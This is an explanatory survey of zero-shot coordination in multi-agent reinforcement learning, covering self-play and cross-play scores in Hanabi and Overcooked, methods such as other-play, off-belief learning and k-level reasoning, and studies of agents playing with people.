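# Zero-shot coordination between AI agents and what it teaches about working with people

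## How agents trained together fail with unfamiliar partners

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with a partner at the first meeting. It is a problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. One of their examples was driverless cars from different manufacturers, which have to deal with one another every day in situations the firms never rehearsed together. Many researchers also hope that an agent able to cooperate with unfamiliar agents will be able to cooperate with people. Most of the evidence on this question comes from the card game Hanabi and a simplified version of the video game Overcooked.

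Both are fully cooperative games: all players receive the same reward, so nobody can gain at a partner's expense. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) contrasts them with competitive games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and mixed-motive games, where interests partly conflict. Players in a cooperative game may still see different things. The usual formal model for such a game is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it has seen. For two players with policies π₁ and π₂, J(π₁, π₂) is the pair's average total reward.

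The standard way to train agents for such a game is *self-play*. The agent practises with copies of itself, or with one partner that learns alongside it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policies to raise J. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, where players have opposing goals. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains that in a two-player game of this kind, a player who follows one optimal solution loses nothing if the opponent follows a different one.

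In cooperative games, agents that play perfectly with the partners they trained with can still fail with others. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robots on a collision course, each of which can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. One training run produces a pair that always swerves left, another a pair that always swerves right, and neither pair ever collides. But when robots from separate runs are paired, they crash half the time. Swerving left is a *convention*, a way of acting that works only because the partner expects it, such as driving on the left. Self-play does nothing to discourage arbitrary conventions, because the agent only ever trains with a partner that shares them.

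An agent that plans for perfect play can benefit from an opponent's mistakes but suffer from a partner's, because partners share the reward. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with two tiny games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, the agent plans for a reward of 3 against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, it plans for 8 with a perfect partner and gets 1, the worst possible result, when the partner blunders.

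### Self-play and cross-play scores

To measure the failure, researchers repeat the training several times from scratch and then mix the resulting agents. A *self-play score* is what an agent earns with the partner it trained with. A *cross-play score* is what it earns with an agent from a separate run. With S runs the scores fill a table of S rows and S columns, in which J(i, j) is the average score when the agent from run i takes the first seat and the agent from run j takes the second. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the two averages in this way:

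average self-play = (1 / S) × the sum of J(i, i) over all runs i

average cross-play = (1 / (S(S − 1))) × the sum of J(i, j) over all i ≠ j

Average self-play is thus the mean of the diagonal, and average cross-play the mean of everything else. Suppose three runs of one algorithm, in a game worth at most 25 points, gave these invented scores:

| First seat / second seat | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
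| Run A | 20 | 2 | 14 |
| Run B | 4 | 22 | 0 |
| Run C | 16 | 0 | 21 |

The diagonal averages (20 + 22 + 21) / 3 = 21, and the other six entries average 36 / 6 = 6. The 15-point gap is the usual measure of how much the agents depend on habits from their own training.

An average of 6 describes none of these pairs well, because A and C work together tolerably, while B is close to useless with either of them. Scores in real experiments are similarly uneven. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, trained 30 Hanabi agents with three algorithms and tested every combination. Scores rose almost linearly with how often the new partner chose the action that the training partner would have chosen (the correlations were between 0.87 and 0.91).

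Cross-play *within one method* pairs agents that the same algorithm trained in separate runs. It is easy to run and leaves researchers little room to pick convenient partners, but it doesn't measure how well the agents play with those trained by other algorithms. Cross-play *between methods* pairs agents from different algorithms, so the result depends on which algorithms the researcher includes. The two scores can differ. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, agents trained with an algorithm called VDN averaged 7.70 points with one another and 9.97 with agents from the other algorithms.

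Most papers on zero-shot coordination report cross-play between agents trained with the same method, in runs that usually differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events of training. Independent teams would also write different code, which could make coordination harder. Wolski and colleagues tested this by varying the programming details of other-play, a form of self-play that discourages arbitrary choices between equivalent options. In the game Yokai, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one. Varying only the seed may therefore not make the test much easier, at least for this method and game.

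### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. This is hard because players see their partners' cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards a card, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. A hint names a colour or a number and points out every card in a partner's hand that matches it. Discarding recovers a token. If a played card fits no stack, the team loses one of its three lives. Each card on the stacks earns a point, up to 25, but a team that loses all three lives scores 0.

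Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify both the colour and the number of the 25 cards it needs to play. Good players therefore infer more from a hint than its literal content. If a partner points out a single red card and has no other reason to mention it, that card is probably playable, even though its holder still doesn't know its number.

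*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calculates how likely each card played in 425 online games was to fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, and compares this with the actual results. Human pairs failed 26.2 percentage points less often than predicted. Pairs of simple rule-based programs, which mostly played cards they could be certain of, failed 0.6 points more often than predicted. The human games came from a website whose community publishes its own system of conventions, so the difference is probably smaller for casual players. Pairs would also fail less often than predicted if partners merely preferred to hint at playable cards, without any agreed code.

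Learning agents also develop codes, and theirs are often stranger. Bard and colleagues found one agent that used colour hints to mark its partner's fourth card as safe to discard. Another, from a separate run of the same algorithm, used different colours to indicate which card to play. If these two agents play together, one will respond to the other's discard hint by playing a card, and the team may lose a life.

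The same paper tested such agents with copies of themselves and with each other. It used ten of the best two-player agents from separate runs of one algorithm, plus the best agent from a second algorithm, Rainbow. Each pairing played 1,000 games. All of the agents scored 20 points or more with copies of themselves, but the paper summarises the mixed teams as scoring "only slightly more than zero points". The ten agents from the first algorithm had each trained for 20 billion steps, so a lack of practice is unlikely to explain the low scores.

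Two details temper the result. First, a team loses all its points after three misread hints, whereas much earlier work counted the cards played before the failure. Bard and colleagues noted that this choice of scoring matters a good deal when partners are unfamiliar. Second, separate training does not always produce incompatible conventions. Separate runs of Rainbow converged on nearly identical strategies, so Bard and colleagues entered only one of its agents. They suspected that Rainbow's very short memory limited it to a few strategies.

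Machines now score higher at Hanabi than they did in 2019. The best two-player learning agent in that year's paper averaged 23.92 in self-play, while Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, cite 24.61 for a method called SPARTA. That is close to perfect, since some shuffles make a score of 25 impossible. Play with unfamiliar partners has been harder to improve. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) records a game of cut-down Hanabi in which the language models Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2 scored 0 because they made different assumptions about what a hint implies.

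### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues built their version of Overcooked to make coordination difficult in another way. Two cooks share a small kitchen on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and in their experiments a game lasted 400 timesteps. At each timestep, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it.

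Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so they have no hidden information to communicate. The hard part is avoiding collisions and dividing up the work. The five standard layouts differ in how much they test each skill. For example, Cramped Room mostly tests avoiding collisions, while in Forced Coordination neither cook can serve a dish alone.

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) suspected that agents from separate runs fail here because they meet unfamiliar situations, rather than because their conventions clash. An agent that has only cooked with its training partner knows a narrow range of situations. A new partner who leaves plates on unusual counters can create a situation the agent never met in training, and the agent may then stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion. To test this, the researchers collected situations from games between different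 agents and used them as starting points for further practice. Each agent still practised only in self-play, so that agents from different runs could not form shared conventions.

| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Gap after practice from varied situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 71 |
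| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 44 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations explain most of the trouble in Overcooked, and that the game is unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. Results from the Forced Coordination layout support them. Those from Coordination Ring give weaker support, because although the cross-play score doubled from 96 to 198, well over half the gap between self-play and cross-play remained. It seems safe to infer that such a gap can have more than one cause. In Hanabi it usually points to private codes, while in Overcooked it may only mean that an agent is in a situation it doesn't know well.

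### What kind of problem a human partner poses

"Zero-shot coordination" refers to two problems, and papers often shift from one to the other. The strict problem is to find a training method that works when several designers agree on the method but on nothing else. Each designer trains a team with it and keeps one agent, and these agents then meet for a single game. Every partner is therefore trained by the same method. The loose problem is to cooperate at first meeting with any unseen partner. Hu and colleagues use both senses. Their abstract mentions "novel partners they have not seen before (e.g. humans)", while the body of the paper poses the strict problem. Work on Overcooked mostly uses the loose sense.

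An older problem, *ad hoc teamwork*, focuses on the individual agent. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) introduces it with a cyclist who falls in a park abroad. Several passers-by rush to help. They share a goal but no language, and nobody knows who has a phone or who is trained in first aid. The paper calls for an agent that could join such a group. To test a candidate, it proposes repeatedly drawing a random team from a pool of competent teammates, replacing one member with the candidate, and measuring how well the team does. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions behind the problem: the agent has had no chance to coordinate beforehand, it cannot change how its teammates work, and everyone has the same objective.

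In strict zero-shot coordination, designers settle on a method in advance, so they can pick one that makes every robot on a collision course slow down. In ad hoc teamwork, a robot placed among machines from unknown makers has to guess or observe which way the others swerve, without such an agreement. Researchers classify these problems differently. Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork, Treutlein and colleagues keep the two apart, and Du and colleagues put everything under "cooperating with novel partners".

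When an AI agent cooperates with a person, it is doing ad hoc teamwork. If the two have never met, this is also zero-shot coordination in the loose sense, but it doesn't meet the strict definition, because no person has agreed to a training algorithm or been trained by one. Dizdarević and colleagues likewise describe coordination with humans as a specialised form of ad hoc play in which the pool of teammates consists of human strategies.

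Drawing on that pool is slow and expensive, so many studies test agents with a *human proxy*, a model trained on records of human play. Carroll and colleagues split their recorded games in two, then trained one model on each half. Their agent practised with the first model and was tested with the second. Dizdarević and colleagues built their two-player Hanabi proxies from 101,096 games. A proxy makes the test cheap and repeatable, but it reproduces the habits of the people whose games it was trained on. The Hanabi games all came from a single website and followed variants of one community's conventions.

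Since a person is an ad hoc partner, a high cross-play score within one method is evidence about people only if agents that train separately with a common method resemble people who think separately about a common problem and approach it in broadly the same way. Treutlein and colleagues spell out this premise. If it holds, progress on the strict problem should carry over to working with people. Otherwise, even a perfect score shows only that agents trained separately with the same method can coordinate with each other.

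Gessler and colleagues argue that agents unable to coordinate across runs of their own method are unlikely to coordinate with humans. This is a sensible rule of thumb but not a law, since the VDN agents that Yu and colleagues trained did better with other kinds of partners than with other VDN agents.

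## The case for starting with coordination between agents

The idea that agents should first cope with other runs of their own method goes back to Hu and colleagues. If separate runs can't work together, they argued in 2020, the agents are unlikely to work with those from a different process, "let alone humans". Jakob Foerster, one of the paper's four authors, has co-written all the later work discussed in this section, so the case comes largely from one circle of researchers. In its strongest form it runs roughly like this:

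1. People who meet for the first time decide separately what to do, and often still manage to coordinate. Agents that train separately are in a similar position.
2. People manage this partly because they approach the problem in similar ways. A training algorithm that all the designers share stands in for that common approach.
3. An agent that fails even with partners trained by its own method will hardly succeed with people, who are less like it.
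4. Cross-play is therefore a cheap way to weed out training methods before anyone tests them with people.

The comparison between separate training and separate decisions comes from Treutlein and colleagues. Hu and colleagues describe cross-play as a "cheap proxy", and it is certainly easier to run at scale than a trial with people. In their Hanabi experiments, they trained 12 agents with each method and played 10,000 games for every pairing, or more than a million games per method, compared with 40 games in their trial with people.

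An alternative is to learn from records of human play. Hu and colleagues concede that if designers could accurately predict what people will do, they would only need to train a best response, the policy that scores highest with that predicted partner. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, call the use of human data promising in the near term, where enough data exists, but object that it doesn't reveal the principles that make people coordinate as they do. A model of Hanabi players is of little use in a warehouse, but a general principle of coordination might apply in both places. The hope of finding such principles is the main attraction of starting with coordination between agents, though results from a single card game can do little to confirm that they generalize.

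### Necessary or sufficient?

Hu and colleagues call high cross-play "a necessary condition for high zero-shot performance with humans". They don't call it sufficient, and they add that their results don't mean their method will work whenever AI has to cooperate with people. Later papers use similar language. Cui and colleagues call zero-shot coordination a "stepping stone" towards coordination with humans, and *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* calls success in its simple test games "necessary but not sufficient" for coordination in the real world.

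High cross-play isn't enough to show that agents will work well with people. If designers agreed on the same code and random seed, they would all produce the same agent, and the copies would coordinate perfectly with each other. A person would find them no easier to work with. The strict problem rules out such agreements for this reason, but separate runs can also converge on the same strange habits without any agreement.

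The claim that high cross-play is necessary is more plausible, though it also has exceptions. If people always give way to robots in doorways, a robot trained on records of this behaviour will learn to go first. Two such robots will block each other, even though each works well with people. The claim makes most sense for methods that use no information about people, because their agents have only the structure of the game to coordinate on. Even for these methods, Hu and colleagues' argument better supports the claim that agents with low cross-play are unlikely to succeed with people than the claim that they cannot.

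### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the strict problem with a small game. Two players each pull one of ten levers, without communicating. Nine levers are worth 1.0 and one is worth 0.9, but the players score nothing unless they both pull the same lever. The levers have no labels, so players can tell them apart only by their value.

If both players go for the higher payoff of 1.0, each has to pick one of nine identical levers at random. They match one time in nine, so they earn about 0.11 on average. If both pull the odd lever out, they earn 0.9 every time, so the lower-paying lever is the better choice when playing with a stranger.

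Self-play never finds this solution, because two agents that train together can always settle on one of the better levers. In the experiments, self-play agents scored 1.0 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other training runs. Agents trained with other-play, the method Hu and colleagues propose, scored 0.9 with both.

The right choice also depends on how the partner reasons. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent facing partners trained by self-play should pick at random among the nine levers worth 1.0. Its partners never pull the 0.9 lever, so choosing it would score nothing. The 0.9 lever is right only if both players are looking for a solution that strangers could find, which the shared algorithm is supposed to guarantee. The game also leaves out *focal points*, options that people converge on without talking because they stand out, such as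 a lever painted red.

### Other-play

Other-play trains an agent to do well with a partner that has the same general strategy but may have made different arbitrary choices. It uses the *symmetries* of a game, which are the ways of relabelling its states, observations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two of the levers with a reward of 1.0 is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not, because it changes their rewards.

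For two players, other-play looks for the pair of policies

π* = arg max over π of E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ], with φ drawn at random from Φ

Here π¹ and π² are the two players' policies, π is the pair, and J is the average total reward, as before. Φ is the set of all the game's symmetries, and φ is one of them, drawn with equal probability. The partner's policy after the relabelling is φ(π²). For example, if π² always pulls lever 3 and φ swaps levers 3 and 7, φ(π²) always pulls lever 7. E is the average over draws of φ, and "arg max" selects the pair of policies with the highest average. If the game's only symmetry is the one that leaves everything unchanged, the formula reduces to ordinary self-play.

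In the lever game, a pair that always pulls lever 3 scores 1.0 in self-play. Other-play randomly relabels the nine equivalent levers, so the partner is equally likely to pull any of them and the pair's average score falls to 0.11. Relabelling never moves the 0.9 lever, so a pair that always pulls it still scores 0.9, the highest score under other-play.

The researchers implement this by changing what the agents see, without changing the learning algorithm. At the start of each training game, every agent receives its own random relabelling, which applies to its observations and actions until the game ends. Hanabi's symmetries are the 120 ways of permuting its five colours. Suppose one agent starts using red hints to mean "play your newest card". Its partner sees those hints as green in one game and yellow in the next, so it never learns the code.

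Some private codes survive other-play. Numbers look the same to both players, so agents can still attach special meanings to number hints. They can also use a code that doesn't depend on which colour they name. Hu and colleagues found an agent trained this way for which any colour hint meant "play your fifth card".

The paper also argues that other-play is the best algorithm designers could agree on when they share no labels. Treutlein and colleagues later found a gap in the proof, because several incompatible policies can tie for the best other-play score. In practice, someone also has to specify the symmetries for the algorithm, and these are obvious in Hanabi but may not be in a busy kitchen or on a road.

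### Results in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues added other-play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest learning method for Hanabi. They also tested an auxiliary task in which the agent predicts whether a card is playable, safe to discard or still unknown. For each combination of methods, they trained 12 agents, using four network designs and three random seeds.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
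|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 with almost no loss in self-play, which is strong evidence that incompatible colour codes cause much of the failure to coordinate in Hanabi. But the auxiliary task alone did slightly better than other-play alone. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to act on what hints literally establish. Since it was designed specifically for Hanabi, much of the best score in the table comes from knowledge of the game, and only part from a principle that might apply to other games.

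The gain from other-play also depends on the learning algorithm and the network. SAD agents trained with other-play cooperated almost perfectly when they used the simplest networks, but larger networks led to more varied strategies and lower cross-play scores. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) applied other-play to a newer algorithm, independent PPO, and found a much smaller improvement, from 4.02 to 8.61.

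They did far better with a broader notion of symmetry. A relabelling counts as an *expected return symmetry* if it turns every top-scoring policy into another top-scoring policy, even when it changes the rules of the game. Their agents learn these relabellings from policies they have trained themselves, so nobody has to specify the symmetries beforehand. With 11 learned relabellings, the cross-play score in Hanabi reached 21.64. Agents can evidently develop incompatible habits unrelated to the names of the colours.

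### The trial with 20 board-game players

Hu and colleagues then tested two bots with people. They recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with each bot, in random order, and received no information about how the bots worked or had been trained. One bot had the best cross-play score of the agents trained with both other-play and the auxiliary task. The other had the best cross-play score of the self-play agents the researchers downloaded from an earlier project.

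Since some decks are harder than others, two people played each deck, one with each bot.

| | Other-play bot | Self-play bot |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with people | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Standard error | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| Games lost early | 45% | 85% |
| Decks with the higher score | 15 | 3 |

The bots tied on the remaining two decks. A result this lopsided would be unlikely if the bots were equally good (p = 0.004), so the trial gives fairly strong evidence that people like these participants score higher with the first bot. Teams in this trial kept their points after losing all three lives, so both averages would have been lower under the stricter rule.

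The trial is much weaker evidence about other-play in general. It included only one agent from each method, and another training run might have produced a better or worse partner. The bots were also trained in different set-ups, so we can't attribute the 6.6-point difference to the relabelling alone. Older techniques could also achieve comparable results. Hu and colleagues mention a hand-written program from 2017, designed to play well with humans, that averaged about 15 points with people, although with different players and decks.

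The self-play bot is a more interesting problem for the argument. It scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, not far below the 22.07 that the other-play agents averaged with a more varied set of partners. Yet people lost 17 of their 20 games with it. A researcher who looked only at its cross-play score would have thought it a promising partner for humans. This result is consistent with a high cross-play score being necessary for working well with people, but it shows that a high score isn't sufficient.

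In another example from the same paper, the researchers trained two separate groups of four agents, and each agent practised with all the members of its group. Agents from different groups averaged about 20 points together, but the researchers found them hard to play with. The groups used colour hints in quite different ways, but their agents still scored well together because they seldom gave any.

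### Off-belief learning

Other-play removes codes that depend on arbitrary labels. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), by several of the same researchers, goes further by first removing all conventions, then letting agents build new ones in a controlled way. Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* (2022) explains the idea with a game between two strangers, Alice and Bob.

Alice draws a card that is either red or blue. Bob can't see it and has to guess its colour, and they both win $5 if he guesses correctly. Alice can send him a 1 or a 2 for free, or pay $1 to show him the card. Agents trained together soon settle on a code, such as 1 for blue and 2 for red, and earn the full $5. They would average $2.50 with agents from other training runs, because half of those agents would have learned the opposite code. Showing the card earns $4 with any sensible partner. Meta AI calls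 this *grounded* play, meaning that it relies only on what the rules make certain, and argues that human strangers would also show the card.

Off-belief learning reaches this solution in the following steps:

1. The designers choose a starting policy, π₀, which is normally to act completely at random.
2. The agents learn a new policy, π₁. Whenever an agent interprets what has already happened, it assumes that all past moves came from π₀. Bob therefore treats a 1 or a 2 as a random number, which says nothing about the card. If Alice shows him the card, he knows its colour whatever her reasons were.
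3. When an agent considers what will happen next, it assumes that everyone will follow π₁. Alice can therefore work out that Bob will ignore her numbers but respond sensibly to the card, and she learns to pay the dollar.
4. The designers can then use π₁ as the new starting policy and repeat the process, which produces π₂, π₃ and so on.

The method works because it treats the past and the future differently. If Alice also expected Bob to act at random in the future, she would have no reason to show him anything. An agent trained to do well with a random partner learns to play alone, whereas π₁ can still plan on a competent partner. The procedure also leads to a unique result for a given starting policy, so separate runs that start from the same policy should produce compatible agents with nothing else agreed in advance.

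The later levels bring conventions back. A grounded Hanabi player has good reason to hint at playable cards, since these are the cards a partner can use. An agent at the next level assumes that its partner's past hints came from such a player. Like good human players, it can then infer that a hinted card is probably playable even if the hint doesn't prove it. Because every agent builds its conventions from the same starting point, agents from different runs should develop the same ones. In the comparison by Cui and colleagues, fourth-level agents scored 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play, so changing partners barely lowered their score. When paired with a bot trained on human games, they also scored much better than other-play agents did.

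In a game as large as Hanabi, the agent can't calculate exactly which cards it would be holding if all earlier moves had been random. It estimates them with a trained belief model and needs a simulator to continue the game from the estimated cards. *Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) points out that this belief model suffers from covariate shift, meaning that it is applied to situations unlike those in its training data, and proposes two methods to reduce the resulting errors.

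Off-belief learning also can't help when there are no past moves, because it works by changing how agents interpret them. In the one-round lever game, it amounts to ordinary self-play.

Off-belief learning can also discard useful information. Muglich and colleagues describe a game in which two players each choose one of three identical levers in each of two rounds. A good strategy is to choose at random in the first round, then repeat the choice if the players matched, or switch to the lever neither has used if they didn't. Other-play finds this strategy, but off-belief learning doesn't, at least when the players move in turn, because agents that treat each other's choices as random end up choosing at random themselves.

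### K-level reasoning

K-level reasoning also builds up from random play, but more simply. It comes from behavioural game theory, the study of how people actually play games, where researchers use it to explain decisions that standard theory fails to predict. A level-0 player acts at random, a level-1 player does whatever works best with a level-0 partner, a level-2 player does the same with a level-1 partner, and so on. In a related model, the cognitive hierarchy, each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels.

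This seemed a natural way to obtain humanlike partners, but when Hu and colleagues tried both models in their 2020 paper, neither worked. They trained ten levels of k-level agents one after another, and the cross-play score peaked at 6.87 at level 9, then fell to 2.05 at level 10. The cognitive hierarchy never scored above 2.48 in five levels, which took several days to train.

Cui and colleagues later made k-level reasoning work in Hanabi. Their main change was to train all five levels at the same time, so that each agent practised with a partner that was still learning. The table compares the top-level agents with those from a version that trained each level for 24 hours before starting the next.

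| Result at level 5 | Levels trained in sequence | Levels trained together |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-play with other level-5 agents | 17.17 | 22.14 |
| Score with its own level-4 partner | 22.77 | 23.47 |
| Score with a level-4 agent from another run | 17.04 | 23.16 |
| Games lost early with its own level-4 partner | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Games lost early with a level-4 agent from another run | 19.8% | 0.6% |

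When the levels trained in sequence, each agent adapted too closely to the finished agent below it, and a private code could develop between two levels and spread upwards. Such codes are harder to establish when the levels train at the same time, because each agent's partner keeps changing. Early in training, the partner's moves are also quite random and carry little hidden meaning, so the agent has to rely more on the literal meaning of the hints. Cui and colleagues then trained one more agent alongside the others, as a best response to the whole series, and this raised cross-play to 23.29.

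Training the levels together doesn't explain the whole recovery. Even the sequential version by Cui and colleagues scored 17.17, far above anything in the 2020 experiments, so other differences between the two implementations must have mattered more than the new schedule. They credit modern engineering practices for part of their success. This is a reason to be careful with negative results in this field, since a poor first implementation may make a useful principle look useless.

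K-level reasoning succeeds in Hanabi, but it isn't a general solution. In the lever game, a level-1 player who expects a random partner scores 0.10 on average by pulling a lever worth 1.0, and only 0.09 by pulling the odd one. The player therefore picks one of the nine equivalent levers arbitrarily, and higher levels copy that choice. Hu and colleagues had noted in 2020 that the method was bound to fail in this game.

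### Ordinary self-play with more randomness

More recent work suggests that special algorithms may not always be necessary. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) returns to standard self-play but strengthens *entropy regularisation*, a common technique that gives an agent a bonus during training for keeping its choices random. After training, the researchers remove the randomness by making the agent always choose its most probable action.

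One of their examples resembles the robots on a collision course. Two players earn 2 points if they both choose the first option or both choose the second, and lose 2 if one chooses each. If either player chooses the third option, they earn 1. Ordinary self-play settles on one of the first two options, so separately trained agents average 0 when paired with one another. With a strong enough bonus for randomness, training no longer settles on either of these options, and the safe third option becomes the most likely choice in every run.

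Forkel and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised form of training. Above some level of regularisation, every run converges to the same pair of policies, which treat all the game's symmetries alike. In Hanabi, the recipe required no knowledge of the game's symmetries, yet it gave almost perfect cross-play and beat all the earlier specialised methods, including other-play and off-belief learning.

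The proof guarantees that the runs will agree, which helps anyone who wants compatible agents, but it doesn't guarantee that they will agree on a good way to play. This limits how much we can conclude from cross-play scores. In Yokai, and in a small game built to show the problem, the amount of randomness needed to make all runs agree led to extremely poor play. Muglich and colleagues report a related result from one layout of OvercookedV2, a version of Overcooked with hidden information. Their method raised cross-play scores from 6.74 to 15.8 but lowered self-play scores from 162.33 to 27.81, so the gap between the two shrank almost entirely because agents got worse at working with their own partners.

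## The case for learning from human data

Designers can raise cross-play scores without looking at how people behave. In the rival approach, they use records of people doing the task to build a model of what people do, then train an agent to work well with that model. Carroll and colleagues made the best-known case for this approach in 2019, a year before other-play appeared.

Carroll and colleagues wanted to explain why programs trained only with other programs had beaten human experts at games such as Go, even though learning systems often fail in situations unlike those they trained on, a problem called distributional shift. They attributed the success to competition, since human blunders help an opponent but hurt a partner. Mixed teams of people and AI had also done well in the team game Dota, but the researchers suspected that this owed more to the AI's individual skill than to coordination.

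"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" gives an example from the cooking game Overcooked. A person stands near the plates and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. Because of the kitchen's shape, the team would do best if the person fetched the onion and the agent delivered the soup. But the person is probably going for a plate. An agent that expects perfect play assumes the person will fetch the onion, so it goes for a plate too, and nobody fills the pot.

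An agent that works with people therefore needs realistic expectations about imperfect partners. Those expectations don't necessarily have to come from recordings of people, and Carroll and colleagues tested how much recordings help.

### The Overcooked study

The researchers recruited pairs of players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After removing incomplete and very poor games, they had 12 to 17 games for each of the five layouts, most of them about 1,200 timesteps long. They then used *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation.

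Each layout had one clone for training and another, the human proxy, for testing, each based on a random half of the games. Without this split, an agent could have scored well just by learning the quirks of the model it was tested with.

Because the clones had so few games to learn from, the researchers summarised each situation in 64 hand-chosen numbers, such as the position of the nearest onion relative to the player. Some clones still got stuck, for instance by walking into each other indefinitely, so the researchers made them act at random after three timesteps in the same place. In the two hardest layouts, pairs of clones scored well below an average human pair.

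The study compared these agents:

- Self-play agents, which practised only with themselves.
- Agents from population-based training, in which three agents practised with one another and an altered copy of the best regularly replaced the worst.
- A planner that worked out a nearly optimal plan for both cooks and revised it after every move.
- A best response to the training clone, produced by reinforcement learning, and a planner that used the same clone to predict its partner.
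- The training clone itself.

The best-response agent usually began training in self-play and gradually shifted to training with the clone. Agents that trained with a competent clone from the start tended to let it do all the work.

The self-play and population-based agents did extremely well when paired with themselves, but they struggled to match even the plain clone when paired with the proxy. The best response scored much higher with the proxy. Its score came closer to that of a reference agent that had trained with the proxy itself and so showed what was achievable with perfect knowledge of the partner.

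The planners were practical on only two layouts, and their results were less encouraging. A planner with an exact model of the proxy did well. When it used the other clone to predict the proxy instead, the pair often got stuck in loops for the rest of the game. Both clones came from the same pool of players, so an agent that relies completely on a model of its partner can fail even when the model is close.

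Carroll and colleagues then tested three of the agents with 60 people, each of whom played all five layouts with one agent. The best response did better than the self-play and population-based agents on three layouts and about as well as the better of them on the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant over both self-play (p = 0.01) and population-based training (p < 0.01).

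The paper says that the pattern held with people "though less strongly", and suggests that this is because people adapt. In Cramped Room, for example, self-play agents kept to one route to the serving counter even if somebody was in the way. People learned to move, which the proxy couldn't do, so tests with the proxy overstated how badly self-play agents would do with people.

The main analysis also leaves out 41 games. Many participants knew that their partner was an AI and spent their time testing it, for example by blocking its path. With all the games included, the advantage over self-play is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

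The population in the 2019 study had only three members, far fewer than in later work, and the results have another possible explanation. Clones behave more randomly than self-play partners, so the best response may have benefited from seeing more varied situations, whether or not the clone resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely because the population-based agents and planners had also failed, but they accepted that wide enough training might recover most of the lost performance. Gessler and colleagues later found that varied starting points closed much of the cross-play gap in Overcooked, which makes this explanation more plausible, although they measured play between agents rather than with people. The 2019 study therefore gives good evidence that a crude model of people was better than none for the agents of its time, but weaker evidence that human data is indispensable.

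### A Hanabi agent trained with a copy of one player

A designer who knows a game well can build a useful model of human play from few recorded decisions. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes Cyclone, a Hanabi agent built for a contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Cyclone learned from 376 decisions, all made by Kantack.

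Cyclone scores each legal move with a weighted sum of twelve factors, such as the chance that a card is playable or safe to discard. Kantack first searched for the weights that best reproduced the recorded decisions, and the resulting clone agreed with 64.2% of them. Kantack then searched for the weights that scored highest with this clone as a partner.

Cyclone's style changed in response to its partner's. It came to discard more readily than the clone did, probably so that its partner would have to discard less. It also put more than six times as much weight on the chance that its partner would play a playable card.

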